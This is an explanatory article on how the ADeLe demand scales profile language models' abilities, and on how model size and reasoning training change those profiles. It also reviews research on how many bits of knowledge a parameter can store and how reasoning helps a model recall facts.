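# How the ability profiles of language models change with model size and reasoning training

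## What is an ability profile, and what might change it?

An ability profile shows how strong a language model is in each of several abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension or knowledge of the natural sciences. Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which also lets them answer questions, write code and hold conversations. Researchers usually compare them by the percentage of questions they get right on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A profile instead has one number for each ability, on the same scale researchers use to rate how much of that ability a question requires.

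*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) reports ability profiles of 15 models, computed from their answers to 16,108 questions. A revised version appeared in *Nature* under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). In these profiles, knowledge seems to depend mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length before answering are better at logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, at picking out relevant information and reasoning about other people's minds. To judge these findings, one has to know what the numbers in a profile mean and what changes when a developer makes a model bigger or trains it to reason.

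### What a single percentage leaves out

MedCalcBench, a benchmark of medical calculations, requires a model to recall medical formulas, extract the relevant facts from a patient's record, and do arithmetic. If a new model scores ten points higher than an old one, it may know more formulas, be better at finding the relevant facts, or make fewer arithmetic errors. We can't tell which from the score alone.

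Other benchmarks mix abilities less obviously. Civil Service Examination, for example, is presented by its developers as a test of logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that its questions also require a good deal of nearly every other ability they rated, apart from spatial reasoning and verbal expression.

Differences in difficulty also make benchmark scores hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. That score barely helps predict whether the model will solve a particular problem from the same examination, even one known to be very easy or very hard, and it is a poor guide to the model's performance on other mathematics benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an overview of the research for general readers, reports that a single model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning"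 and below 15% on a more demanding one.

### The 18 demand scales

To separate ability from difficulty, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate each question in 20 existing benchmarks on 18 scales, following a written rubric with three examples for every level. Each rating, called a demand level, runs from 0 (the question requires none of that ability) to 5+. The set of rated questions is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". As a check, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale themselves and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

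Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities and five cover knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a question harder without requiring a particular ability. The descriptions below condense those on the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

| Group | Scale | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Attention and scan | Locating and focusing on specific elements in a body of material |
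| Cognitive | Verbal comprehension | Understanding text and stories |
| Cognitive | Verbal expression | Putting ideas and stories into words |
| Cognitive | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts, drawing analogies, generalising from examples |
| Cognitive | Identifying relevant information | Recognising what helps to solve the task and what does not |
| Cognitive | Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and regulating several lines of thought |
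| Cognitive | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising what one knows, does not know or is unsure of |
| Cognitive | Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe, want, intend and feel |
| Cognitive | Logical reasoning | Applying rules and procedures to premises to reach conclusions |
| Cognitive | Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities |
| Cognitive | Spatio-physical reasoning | Understanding positions of objects and predicting how they interact |
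| Knowledge | Applied sciences | Medicine, law, business, engineering and similar fields |
| Knowledge | Customary everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up from daily life and media |
| Knowledge | Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science, statistics |
| Knowledge | Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology, earth sciences |
| Knowledge | Social sciences | History, psychology, literature, philosophy |
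| Other | Atypicality | How unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere |
| Other | Volume | How long the task takes |

Identifying relevant information, critical thinking processes, and calibrating knowns and unknowns are the three metacognition scales. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking.

Four of the five knowledge scales follow the stages of formal education. On the natural sciences scale, a request to analyse the symbolism in *Hamlet* is at level 0 because it requires no knowledge of natural science. Level 1 covers elementary school science, such as the fact that living things need food, water and air. Level 2 covers middle school (the water cycle), level 3 high school (Newton's three laws of motion), level 4 undergraduate study (molecular orbital theory), and level 5+ graduate study or beyond (the theoretical frameworks of string theory).

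The same question can be at opposite ends of two scales. For example, the rubrics of Zhou and colleagues include a competition problem in which the solver must find the smallest possible number of pieces when a polygon with 2,019 sides is cut along a regular pattern of diagonals. The problem is an example of the highest level of logical reasoning but only level 1 of spatio-physical reasoning, because the second scale measures the least spatial thinking needed to solve a problem.

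Volume is roughly the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs to read and complete the task. Level 1 runs from one second to one minute, level 2 from one to ten minutes, and level 3 from ten to 100 minutes. Each further level is ten times longer, so level 5+ begins at 1,000 minutes, or about 16 hours. The scale is included because test designers can make a question harder just by adding more work. For example, if an exercise has ten simple additions and earns credit only when all ten are right, more people and models will fail it than would fail a single addition, but it requires the same level of quantitative reasoning.

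Atypicality accounts for the opposite problem, that some questions are easier than they look because a model memorised the answers in training. "What is 2 + 2?" has level 0. Adding a four-digit number to a five-digit one has level 2, and a sum of a 16-digit number and a 17-digit one, which almost certainly appears in no textbook, has level 3.

A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance of getting a question wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options. It describes the question's format, so models have no ability level on it.

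### How to read a profile

A model's ability level on a scale is the demand level at which its chance of success is one half. For example, a model with an ability level of 4 in logical reasoning answers about half of the level-4 questions correctly, more than half at level 3 and fewer than half at level 5. A model can have an ability level above 5 on scales whose top rating is 5+ because it can succeed on more than half of the hardest questions.

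Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0) on the same scales. The model exceeds every demand except the second, where it has a 2 and needs a 4, so we should predict that it will fail because of the second ability. Raising the third ability from 4 to 5 would not help, but raising the second from 2 to 4 would give the model about even odds of success. These conclusions depend on the assumption that a surplus of one ability cannot make up for a shortage of another. That seems right for someone who reasons well but has never heard of molecular orbitals, though less obviously so for someone who could derive a formula they have forgotten.

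A model's ability level on a scale comes from its characteristic curve, which plots its success rate against the level of demand on that scale. The researchers fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the success rates at levels 1 to 5 and take the area under it as the ability level. This area is almost the same as the level at which success falls to 50%, provided the model gets nearly all the easiest questions right. Other demands can also make a question hard, so at each level the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, called the dominant slice. For example, a question about a 58-year-old patient has level 2 for identifying relevant information but level 5 for knowledge of applied sciences. They exclude it from the level-2 slice because a failure on it would probably reflect missing medical knowledge. Choices in both the slicing and the fitting can change the result.

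A model's ability level does not depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, answered 62% of the 3,785 questions in its slices for knowledge of the natural sciences, and its ability level was 4.3. If someone repeated each of the 699 level-5 questions 500 times, the percentage would drop below 40, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the ability level. The other models in the comparison don't affect it either, because the calculation uses only Llama's answers.

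### Making a model bigger, and training it to reason

In AI, "scale" can also mean the size of a model or of the effort that goes into training it, which is unrelated to demand scales. It can refer to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the amount of text in the training data, or the computing power used in training. These usually rise together. Each word takes more computation to process in training when a model has more parameters, so the total computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of words. Developers also often train their larger models on more text. A comparison between a small model and a large one therefore rarely isolates the effect of parameter count, even when that is the only figure the developer has published.

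Reasoning training is ambiguous in a different way. It produces a model that writes out a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps of its working, before it gives an answer. The model can use what it has already written, for example by carrying a partial result forward or by starting again after finding a contradiction. But ordinary models can also write a chain of thought when instructed to, and Zhou and colleagues instructed all the ordinary models in their comparison to do so. Their results therefore compare models specially trained to work this way with models that were only instructed to.

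A developer can provide reasoning training in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times and a program scores the attempts, for instance by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem, so nobody has to write out an example solution. The training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the kind of working that scored well more likely. In imitation, the developer collects worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model and trains another model to reproduce them word by word.

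Imitation of this kind is a form of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation need not involve reasoning, since a developer can also distil short answers or a style of conversation. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with reinforcement learning, then used R1's outputs to train four much smaller models from the Qwen family, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. These four are among the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues profiled, and they count as reasoning models alongside OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini.

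The difference matters when explaining a change in a profile. A model trained by reinforcement learns from its own attempts, while a distilled model is trained on a great deal of text written by a more capable model, which may contain facts as well as habits of reasoning. If a distilled model has more knowledge than its predecessor, that knowledge could have come from at least two sources.

### A higher profile or a differently shaped one

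Either change could raise all abilities by a similar amount, or it could raise some more than others and so alter the profile's shape. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference.

| Invented model | Knowledge of natural sciences | Logical reasoning | Verbal comprehension | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Successor A | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Successor B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
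| Successor C | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |

Successor A has gained one level in all three abilities. Its profile has the same shape as before, and logical reasoning is still its weakest ability by the same margin. Successor B has gained three levels in logical reasoning and none elsewhere, so logical reasoning has gone from its weakest ability to its strongest. A and B have equal averages, and they might well get similar percentages on a benchmark that draws evenly on all three abilities.

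Successor C is probably closest to what happens in practice. All three abilities have risen, logical reasoning by two and a half levels and the other two by one level each. Someone who looked only at the first column would see that knowledge rose but miss the larger rise in logical reasoning. So "knowledge rises with parameter count" could mean that knowledge rises along with everything else, or that it rises more than the other abilities do. Knowledge is a special case only if it rises more, and showing that requires looking at the other abilities too.

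Comparing gains across abilities requires one level of knowledge to be about as large a step as one level of logic. Zhou and colleagues designed their scales to meet this requirement. They used education statistics to estimate that about one person in ten could answer a typical level-2 knowledge question, one in a hundred a level-3 question and one in a thousand a level-4 question, and then aimed for the same steps on every other scale. The steps are based on some data for knowledge but are a rule of thumb for the cognitive scales, so a claim that one ability rose by two levels and another by one is only as reliable as that rule. Comparing the same ability in two models does not depend on it.

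## Which abilities rise with parameter count?

Within a model family, larger models generally have higher levels of most abilities. Zhou and colleagues conclude that size mostly determines how much a model knows. They have good evidence that small models trained to reason still lag in knowledge, but weaker evidence that knowledge rises faster than other abilities as models grow. The models they compare also differ in more than size.

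### Fifteen models in three families

The 15 models come from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMA series, and the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. After learning to predict text, most received instruction training, which teaches a model to respond to requests instead of just continuing the text. Developers train the model to imitate example answers, and often reward it for the kinds of answers people prefer.

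In the table, B stands for billion, and accuracy is the share of the 16,108 ADeLe questions that a model answered correctly.

| Family | Model | Parameters | Training after text prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Babbage-002 | 1.3B | None | 0.102 |
| OpenAI | Davinci-002 | 175B | None | 0.157 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not published | Instruction | 0.414 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | Not published | Instruction | 0.713 |
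| OpenAI | o1-mini | Not published | Instruction and reasoning | 0.770 |
| OpenAI | o1 | Not published | Instruction and reasoning | 0.843 |
| LLaMA | 3.2 1B | 1B | Instruction | 0.216 |
| LLaMA | 3.2 3B | 3B | Instruction | 0.378 |
| LLaMA | 3.2 11B | 11B | Instruction | 0.463 |
| LLaMA | 3.2 90B | 90B | Instruction | 0.645 |
| LLaMA | 3.1 405B | 405B | Instruction | 0.683 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5B | 1.5B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 0.353 |
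| Distilled Qwen | 7B | 7B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 0.555 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14B | 14B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 0.698 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32B | 32B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 0.748 |

Only nine of these models, five LLaMA and four distilled Qwen, are much use for studying size. Four of the OpenAI models have no published parameter count, and the other two never received instruction training, which greatly affects their scores.

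Size also predicts performance poorly across families. The distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters answered slightly more questions correctly than LLaMA 405B, which has 29 times as many parameters. Putting all nine models on one curve would mix the effect of size with that of reasoning training, so each family needs its own curve.

### Ability against size

In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues plot ability level against parameter count for each of the 18 scales, with one line for LLaMA and one for distilled Qwen. The parameter-count axis is logarithmic, so the distance from 1 billion to 10 billion is the same as from 10 billion to 100 billion.

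The supplement plots the ability levels but gives no table of values, and the accompanying text doesn't rank the scales by how steeply they rise. Readers have to judge by eye from small panels whether knowledge of the natural sciences rises faster than logical reasoning, which is a weak basis for saying which abilities rise most.

Zhou and colleagues write that knowledge levels are high in very large models and lower in small and distilled ones. Logical and quantitative reasoning follow size less closely, because small reasoning models do well on them. This pattern supports the view that knowledge depends on size more than reasoning does, but it could also appear if both abilities rise equally fast as models grow.

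As an example with invented numbers, suppose that knowledge and logical reasoning both rise from level 2 to level 4 as a family of ordinary models grows from 7 billion to 400 billion parameters. A developer then gives the 7-billion model reasoning training, which raises its logical reasoning to level 4 but leaves its knowledge at level 2. Across all the models, size now predicts knowledge perfectly but logical reasoning much less well, even though both abilities rose equally with size among the ordinary models. The difference in prediction comes entirely from the small model's reasoning training.

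Size also seems to matter for at least one ability outside the knowledge group. The smaller distilled models have trouble with spatio-physical reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that it may require both a long chain of thought and a large model. The evidence is tentative because the scale has few questions at levels 1 and 2, and the curves fit several models poorly.

The 15 models' characteristic curves are steep and similar for attention and scan and for calibrating knowns and unknowns, with success falling to one half around level 3 or 4. The curves for knowledge of the social sciences are flatter and much further apart, so the models differ more in what they know about history or literature than in how well they locate an item in a passage. Some of that spread presumably comes from size, though the models also differ in training.

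Flat curves make this harder to interpret because they turn small differences in success into large differences in ability level. Suppose a larger model's success rate is 10 percentage points higher than a smaller model's at every level of two scales. If success falls by 40 points per level on the first scale and by 10 points per level on the second, the level at which the larger model succeeds half the time is a quarter of a level higher than the smaller model's on the first scale and a whole level higher on the second. A steep rise in social science knowledge could therefore partly reflect that scale's flat curves.

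Moving up one level may also add more difficulty on some scales than on others, although Zhou and colleagues aimed to make correct answers ten times rarer with each level. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) checked this in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, using questions from school and reasoning tests that have human results. They rated the questions on the same demand scales, then asked several language models to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each one correctly.

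The increase in difficulty from one level to the next differed considerably between abilities. Each level made a correct answer about 32 times rarer for volume, 17 times for attention, 6.7 times for metacognition and 5.1 times for knowledge. For spatial reasoning, and for comprehension and expression, the factor was about 1, so people found questions at higher levels hardly any harder.

If these estimates are right, about 1.7 levels in knowledge cover the same distance as one level in attention (17 is roughly 5.1 to the power of 1.7). Knowledge could then appear to rise faster with size just because its levels are closer together, so even exact values from the plots would not be enough to determine which abilities gain most from size.

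The estimates are rough, though. To test the method, Romero and colleagues gave the language models results from one group of test takers, such as younger people or those from one country, and had the models predict the result for everyone who took the test. The predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning tests and by 12 to 16 points on an international test of school mathematics and science. Estimating results for the whole world is harder, and nobody can check those estimates.

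These problems affect comparisons between scales. The finding that a given ability rises with size is better supported, and it doesn't seem to depend on the mix of questions. Zhou and colleagues randomly removed 90% of the questions whose ratings were almost the same as those of many others, and the profiles they computed from the remaining 6,179 questions were similar to the originals.

The knowledge curves are probably among the most reliable because the test has many knowledge questions. The dominant slices for knowledge of the applied sciences contain about 7,000 questions, compared with 343 for mind modelling and social cognition and 290 for verbal expression. With so few questions, a bump or dip in the size curve for verbal expression could easily be due to chance.

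### Diminishing returns at the top of each family

Zhou and colleagues found that ability levels rise only a little from the second-largest model to the largest, in both families and on nearly all of the scales. They consider this the most notable result of the size comparison and conclude that gains taper off beyond a certain size.

They argue that ability levels are better evidence than accuracy of whether improvement levels off with size. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and in practice it stays below that because some questions are obscure or have a wrong answer in the key. Accuracy therefore has to level off as size increases, even if the models keep improving. Ability levels have no such limit, so if they level off too, the limit on accuracy can't be the explanation.

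Because the accuracies are available as exact numbers, they still allow a rough check. The steps between models vary in size, so the table makes the gains comparable by dividing each gain in accuracy by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the parameter count increases. For example, LLaMA 405B has 4.5 times as many parameters as LLaMA 90B, and the logarithm of 4.5 is 0.65. The gain of 0.038 therefore amounts to 0.06 per tenfold increase in parameters.

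| Step | Increase in parameters | Gain in accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B to 3B | 3.0 times | 0.162 | 0.34 |
| LLaMA 3B to 11B | 3.7 times | 0.085 | 0.15 |
| LLaMA 11B to 90B | 8.2 times | 0.182 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 90B to 405B | 4.5 times | 0.038 | 0.06 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B to 7B | 4.7 times | 0.202 | 0.30 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B to 14B | 2.0 times | 0.143 | 0.48 |
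| Distilled Qwen 14B to 32B | 2.3 times | 0.050 | 0.14 |

In both families, the gain is smallest at the last increase in size, which is consistent with the ability curves. Before that, the gains do not shrink steadily. LLaMA gains more per tenfold increase in parameters between 11B and 90B than between 3B and 11B, and the distilled Qwen models gain most in the middle of their size range.

The 100% limit on accuracy doesn't explain LLaMA's small last step, because that step is still clearly the smallest when measured in odds, which have no upper limit. Going from 75% to 90% accuracy, for example, triples the odds of a correct answer, from 3:1 to 9:1. Over the four steps, LLaMA's odds grow by factors of about 5.2, 1.9, 2.3 and 1.3 per tenfold increase in parameters.

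It's less clear that gains taper beyond a certain size. The slowdown begins at 90 billion parameters for LLaMA and at 14 billion for distilled Qwen, though the models at those points have similar accuracy, 0.645 and 0.698. The questions may be partly responsible for the slowdown. ADeLe has no demand levels above 5, so a model that can already answer most of the questions has less room to show improvement.

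I doubt this is the whole explanation, because OpenAI's o1 reached 0.843 on the same questions. LLaMA 405B also has an ability level of 4.3 in natural sciences, within the range the questions cover. The slowdown is probably real for these models, but the evidence for it comes from a single increase in size in each family.

The calculation in the table uses accuracy, which combines all 18 scales, so it can't show whether gains in knowledge taper off sooner or later than gains in logical reasoning. Evidence for diminishing returns in particular abilities has to come from the ability curves.

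### A hundred times the parameters for little gain

Extra parameters improved accuracy much less than usual in the two oldest-style models in the comparison. Davinci-002 has about 135 times as many parameters as Babbage-002, but its accuracy was only 0.157, compared with 0.102 for Babbage-002. Accuracy therefore rose by less than 0.03 per tenfold increase in parameters, about half the lowest rate between successive LLaMA sizes. LLaMA 1B scored higher than Davinci-002 with less than 1% of its parameters.

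The likely reason is that neither OpenAI model received instruction training. Zhou and colleagues report that both frequently repeat the question instead of solving it. A model that does this fails even questions whose answers it has learned. For example, Davinci-002 might correctly complete the sentence "The powerhouse of the cell is the" but still fail a biology question because it repeats the question.

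Their ability levels are hard to interpret for the same reason. If a model fails most of even the easiest questions, there is no demand level at which it succeeds half the time. The area under its characteristic curve can still be calculated, but it mostly reflects how often the model gives a usable answer. The curves also fit these two models noticeably worse than the other 13.

This pair shows that parameters improve a profile only if the model can use them to answer questions. It doesn't show that a model with 175 billion parameters stores hardly more knowledge than one with 1.3 billion. A fair test of size therefore has to compare models with similar instruction training.

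### What else changes along with size

Even within the LLaMA and Qwen families, models differ in more than size. Isolating the effect of parameter count would require training models of several sizes on the same text and in the same way. Zhou and colleagues instead tested existing models that developers had built for other purposes.

Training data is the most obvious confounder when comparing models' knowledge. A larger model that learned from more text has seen more facts. It may also be able to store more of them, but comparing the finished models can't separate the two effects.

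The LLaMA models come from two releases and were made in different ways. Meta made the 1B and 3B models by cutting down an existing 8B model, then training the result partly on the predictions of larger models. This form of distillation probably makes them better than they would otherwise be. The 405B model belongs to the earlier 3.1 release, and Meta trained it from scratch.

Meta built the 11B and 90B models by adding image-processing parts to text models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. ADeLe consists entirely of text, so the added parameters contribute nothing to the results. If we use 8 and 70 billion in the calculation instead, the gains per tenfold increase in parameters become 0.34, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.05. This slightly strengthens the case for diminishing returns, because the odd dip at 11B disappears and the gains now shrink at every step, though only barely between the second and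 third.

DeepSeek built the 1.5B and 7B models in the distilled Qwen family from Qwen2.5-Math, which specialises in mathematics, and the 14B and 32B models from the general-purpose Qwen2.5. The family's largest gain per tenfold increase in parameter count comes between 7B and 14B, where the starting model changes. A model specialised in mathematics may well do worse on law or history questions than a general model of the same size, so some of the apparent effect of size on knowledge in this family could be an effect of the starting model.

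This matters because the distilled models, the small reasoning models whose knowledge lags behind their reasoning, are important to the argument about knowledge. For two of the four, specialisation in mathematics could contribute to both the weaker knowledge and the stronger reasoning. The LLaMA models don't have this problem, and their accuracy also rises with each step up in size, so it would be surprising if size had no effect on knowledge. It is much harder to say how large that effect is compared with the effect on other abilities.

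We also don't know whether the same curves would hold for current models, since the newest of the 15 came out in early 2025. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* profiles 21 models, including newer ones, but plots ability against release date instead of parameter count. It finds steady, mostly linear growth in every group of abilities, with at least one model now above level 5 in each.

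A trend over time can't replace a size comparison, because developers change data, training methods and model size at the same time. Most leading developers also no longer publish parameter counts. Even if they did, the top of the curves would be hard to measure with the current questions. The lab points out that a model with an ability level above 5 gets its rating from how reliably it answers questions below its limit, because the test has no harder ones.

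## Why does knowledge depend on model size, and can reasoning make up for it?

Controlled experiments suggest that small models know less because a model stores facts in its parameters, and each parameter holds only a few bits of information. Comparing finished models can't show this, because the models differ in training data as well as size. Reasoning often helps a model recall stored facts that it can't bring up directly, but it rarely supplies facts the model never stored.

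### Facts that a model has to store

A model that has learned long addition can add numbers it has never seen, so one procedure answers an unlimited number of questions. But the model can't work out a museum's opening year from anything else it has learned, so it has to store the year for each museum separately or guess.

The storage a fact needs depends on how many answers are possible. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely options, so picking one city out of 200 takes about 7.6 bits (2 to the power of 7.6 is roughly 200). When facts are unrelated, their bits add up, and no training method can avoid this.

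If this is right, better training methods should improve the reasoning of models of a given size over time, but not their knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with about 1,300 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the founding years of minor institutions and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that demand much more reasoning, developer-reported scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month.

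Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy on obscure facts rose by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in size. Ten times the storage probably brings only a fixed gain because obscure facts vastly outnumber famous ones.

The relation with size is partly built into the test, because Li sorted the questions by which of six increasingly large models could answer them, and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. But scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Li did not choose, also followed size closely in the ten models with published results, and hardly changed over time.

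### How many bits a parameter holds

To measure capacity, researchers need training data whose information content they know exactly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li (a different Li) generated biographies of invented people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun at random. These details come to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this adds nothing to the total because a model can derive it from the employer, whose headquarters are always in that city.

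They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on up to 10 million such people. They calculated how many bits each model had learned from the probabilities it gave to the correct names and details. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the figure fell to about 1 bit. The models could also use most of what they had stored. After further training on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half.

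Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on meaningless strings of 64 tokens (the words or word pieces that a model processes). Each token was drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it carries 11 bits of information, and a whole string carries 704. A model that has memorised part of a string predicts its tokens better, and those predictions make it possible to encode the string in fewer bits. The number of bits saved is the amount memorised.

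The researchers trained each model on larger and larger sets of strings until the total amount it memorized stopped rising. A model with 6.9 million parameters memorized at most about 25 million bits, the information in 36,000 complete strings. Across models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits of computer memory for each parameter instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the extra memory did not go into storing data.

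The two estimates differ partly because they count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and personal details, although their models also had to learn the English sentences around them. Morris and colleagues count everything memorised. Their models also saw the data far more often. The reported settings imply that training repeated each string in a set of 36,000 more than 50,000 times. In their largest set, which had 8 million strings repeated roughly 250 times each, a model memorised only a little over half as much as it did from smaller sets.

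Changing the task can lower the figure further. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that memorised random labels instead of whole random strings. The number of bits per parameter doesn't seem to be universal, although capacity grew roughly in proportion to size in all three experiments.

### What a 7B and a 405B model could hold

Multiplying these figures by the parameter count gives the capacity of much larger models. The last row of the table comes from a test in which Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk. The junk was biographies of other people, who almost never appeared more than once in training.

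| Training data | Bits per parameter | 7B model | 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, many repetitions | 3.6 | 25 billion bits | 1,460 billion bits |
| Biographies, 1,000 presentations | 2 | 14 billion bits | 810 billion bits |
| Biographies, 100 presentations | 1 | 7 billion bits | 405 billion bits |
| Biographies, 100 presentations, plus junk | about 0.05 | 0.35 billion bits | 20 billion bits |

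At 2 bits per parameter, the 7B model could hold 14 billion bits (1.75 gigabytes) of facts, and the 405B model about 100 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

This figure is a limit on what models could store. Real models know much less, because ordinary training text does not repeat every fact 1,000 times and models also need parameters for grammar, reasoning and everything else they do. Junk in the training data lowers the amount further. By the figures in the table, a 405B model trained on the junk-filled mixture would store hardly more useful facts than a 7B model trained under ideal conditions. Marking the useful biographies with a special token reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, so much of the loss came from the training data rather than a lack of space.

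The 405B figures are also extrapolated from much smaller models. The largest model in the biography experiments had 500 million parameters, about 1/800 as many, and the largest in the random-string experiments had about 20 million.

### Dividing a fixed budget between parameters and text

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) fixed the amount of computation to separate the effect of parameters from that of training text. A model twice as large could therefore train on only half as much text. Their smallest computation budget, for example, was enough to train a 500-million-parameter model on 2 billion tokens or a 250-million-parameter model on 4 billion.

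Researchers trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, the largest 500 times the smallest. At each budget, they looked for the size at which a model gave the highest probability to correct answers, separately for factual questions and for computer code. They then compared these sizes with the best size for predicting general text. The best models for factual questions were larger and trained on less text, while the best models for code were smaller and trained on more.

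The mix of training data, in which 58% of the documents were rich in facts and only 20% contained code, explains only part of this difference. The researchers varied the share of factual documents from 22% to 85%, and the share of code from 11% to more than 80%. Raising either share increased the best model size for the corresponding skill. But when the shares were equal, the best size was still larger for factual questions than for code. The best sizes were the same only when the data contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual text.

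This is good evidence that knowledge depends on parameters more than at least one other skill does, and it avoids the training differences that complicate the comparison of LLaMA and Qwen models. Code may still gain from size, but a developer with a fixed budget should divide it between parameters and data differently for code than for knowledge. Roberts and colleagues used code to represent reasoning in general, and logical or spatial reasoning may behave differently. They also varied the data mix only at the smallest budget, because repeating the test at larger budgets would have required more than 1,000 additional models.

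### When reasoning can supply a fact

Suppose someone asks a model in which year a scientist turned 40. If the model can recall the scientist's birth year, it can add 40 to get the answer. If it has stored the birth year but can't recall it when asked directly, writing down related facts about the scientist may help it do so. If it never stored the birth year, reasoning can produce little more than an educated guess.

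Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and had it supply the answer without reasoning. They then asked four questions about the fact without the passage, two of them in reverse. For example, a model that can say where the band Oasis played its first gig may still fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it usually got all four questions right.

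Size greatly affected storage in Google's Gemma 3 family. The share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. At 2 bits per parameter, the 27B model could hold 54 billion bits, almost four times Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for Wikipedia and textbooks together, so lack of space can't be the whole reason for the remaining 23%. More likely, many of these facts appeared too rarely in training, or much of the capacity went to other things.

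The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of these facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Reasoning cut the failures to 11% or 12%. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

The test separates stored from missing facts imperfectly. A passage can contain clues that help a model infer the answer, and the test may miss some facts that a model has stored. The facts come from Wikipedia, which most developers use heavily in training, so the strongest models have probably stored a smaller share of more obscure facts than of these.

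### How reasoning helps recall

Reasoning can help models answer even questions that take only one step, partly because it gives them more computation before the answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, so that the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. When they replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on SimpleQA questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. On another set of factual questions, it was 55.4%, compared with 45.7%.

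Real reasoning helped more than this filler, mainly because it brought up related facts. The model named the wrong person when asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its own reasoning, except any that stated the answer, and it still answered correctly.

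Recalling facts this way is risky because the model may invent some of them. On SimpleQA, 41% of final answers were correct when all the checkable claims in the reasoning were true, but only 26% were correct when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the final answer, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

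On average, reasoning helps only a little with obscure facts. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning and found a mean gain of 2.3 points, about the gain expected from 40% more parameters. Results ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17, and Li attributes much of the loss to models more often declining to answer when they reason. The gains were largest on moderately obscure facts and disappeared on the most obscure ones, which few models are likely to have stored.

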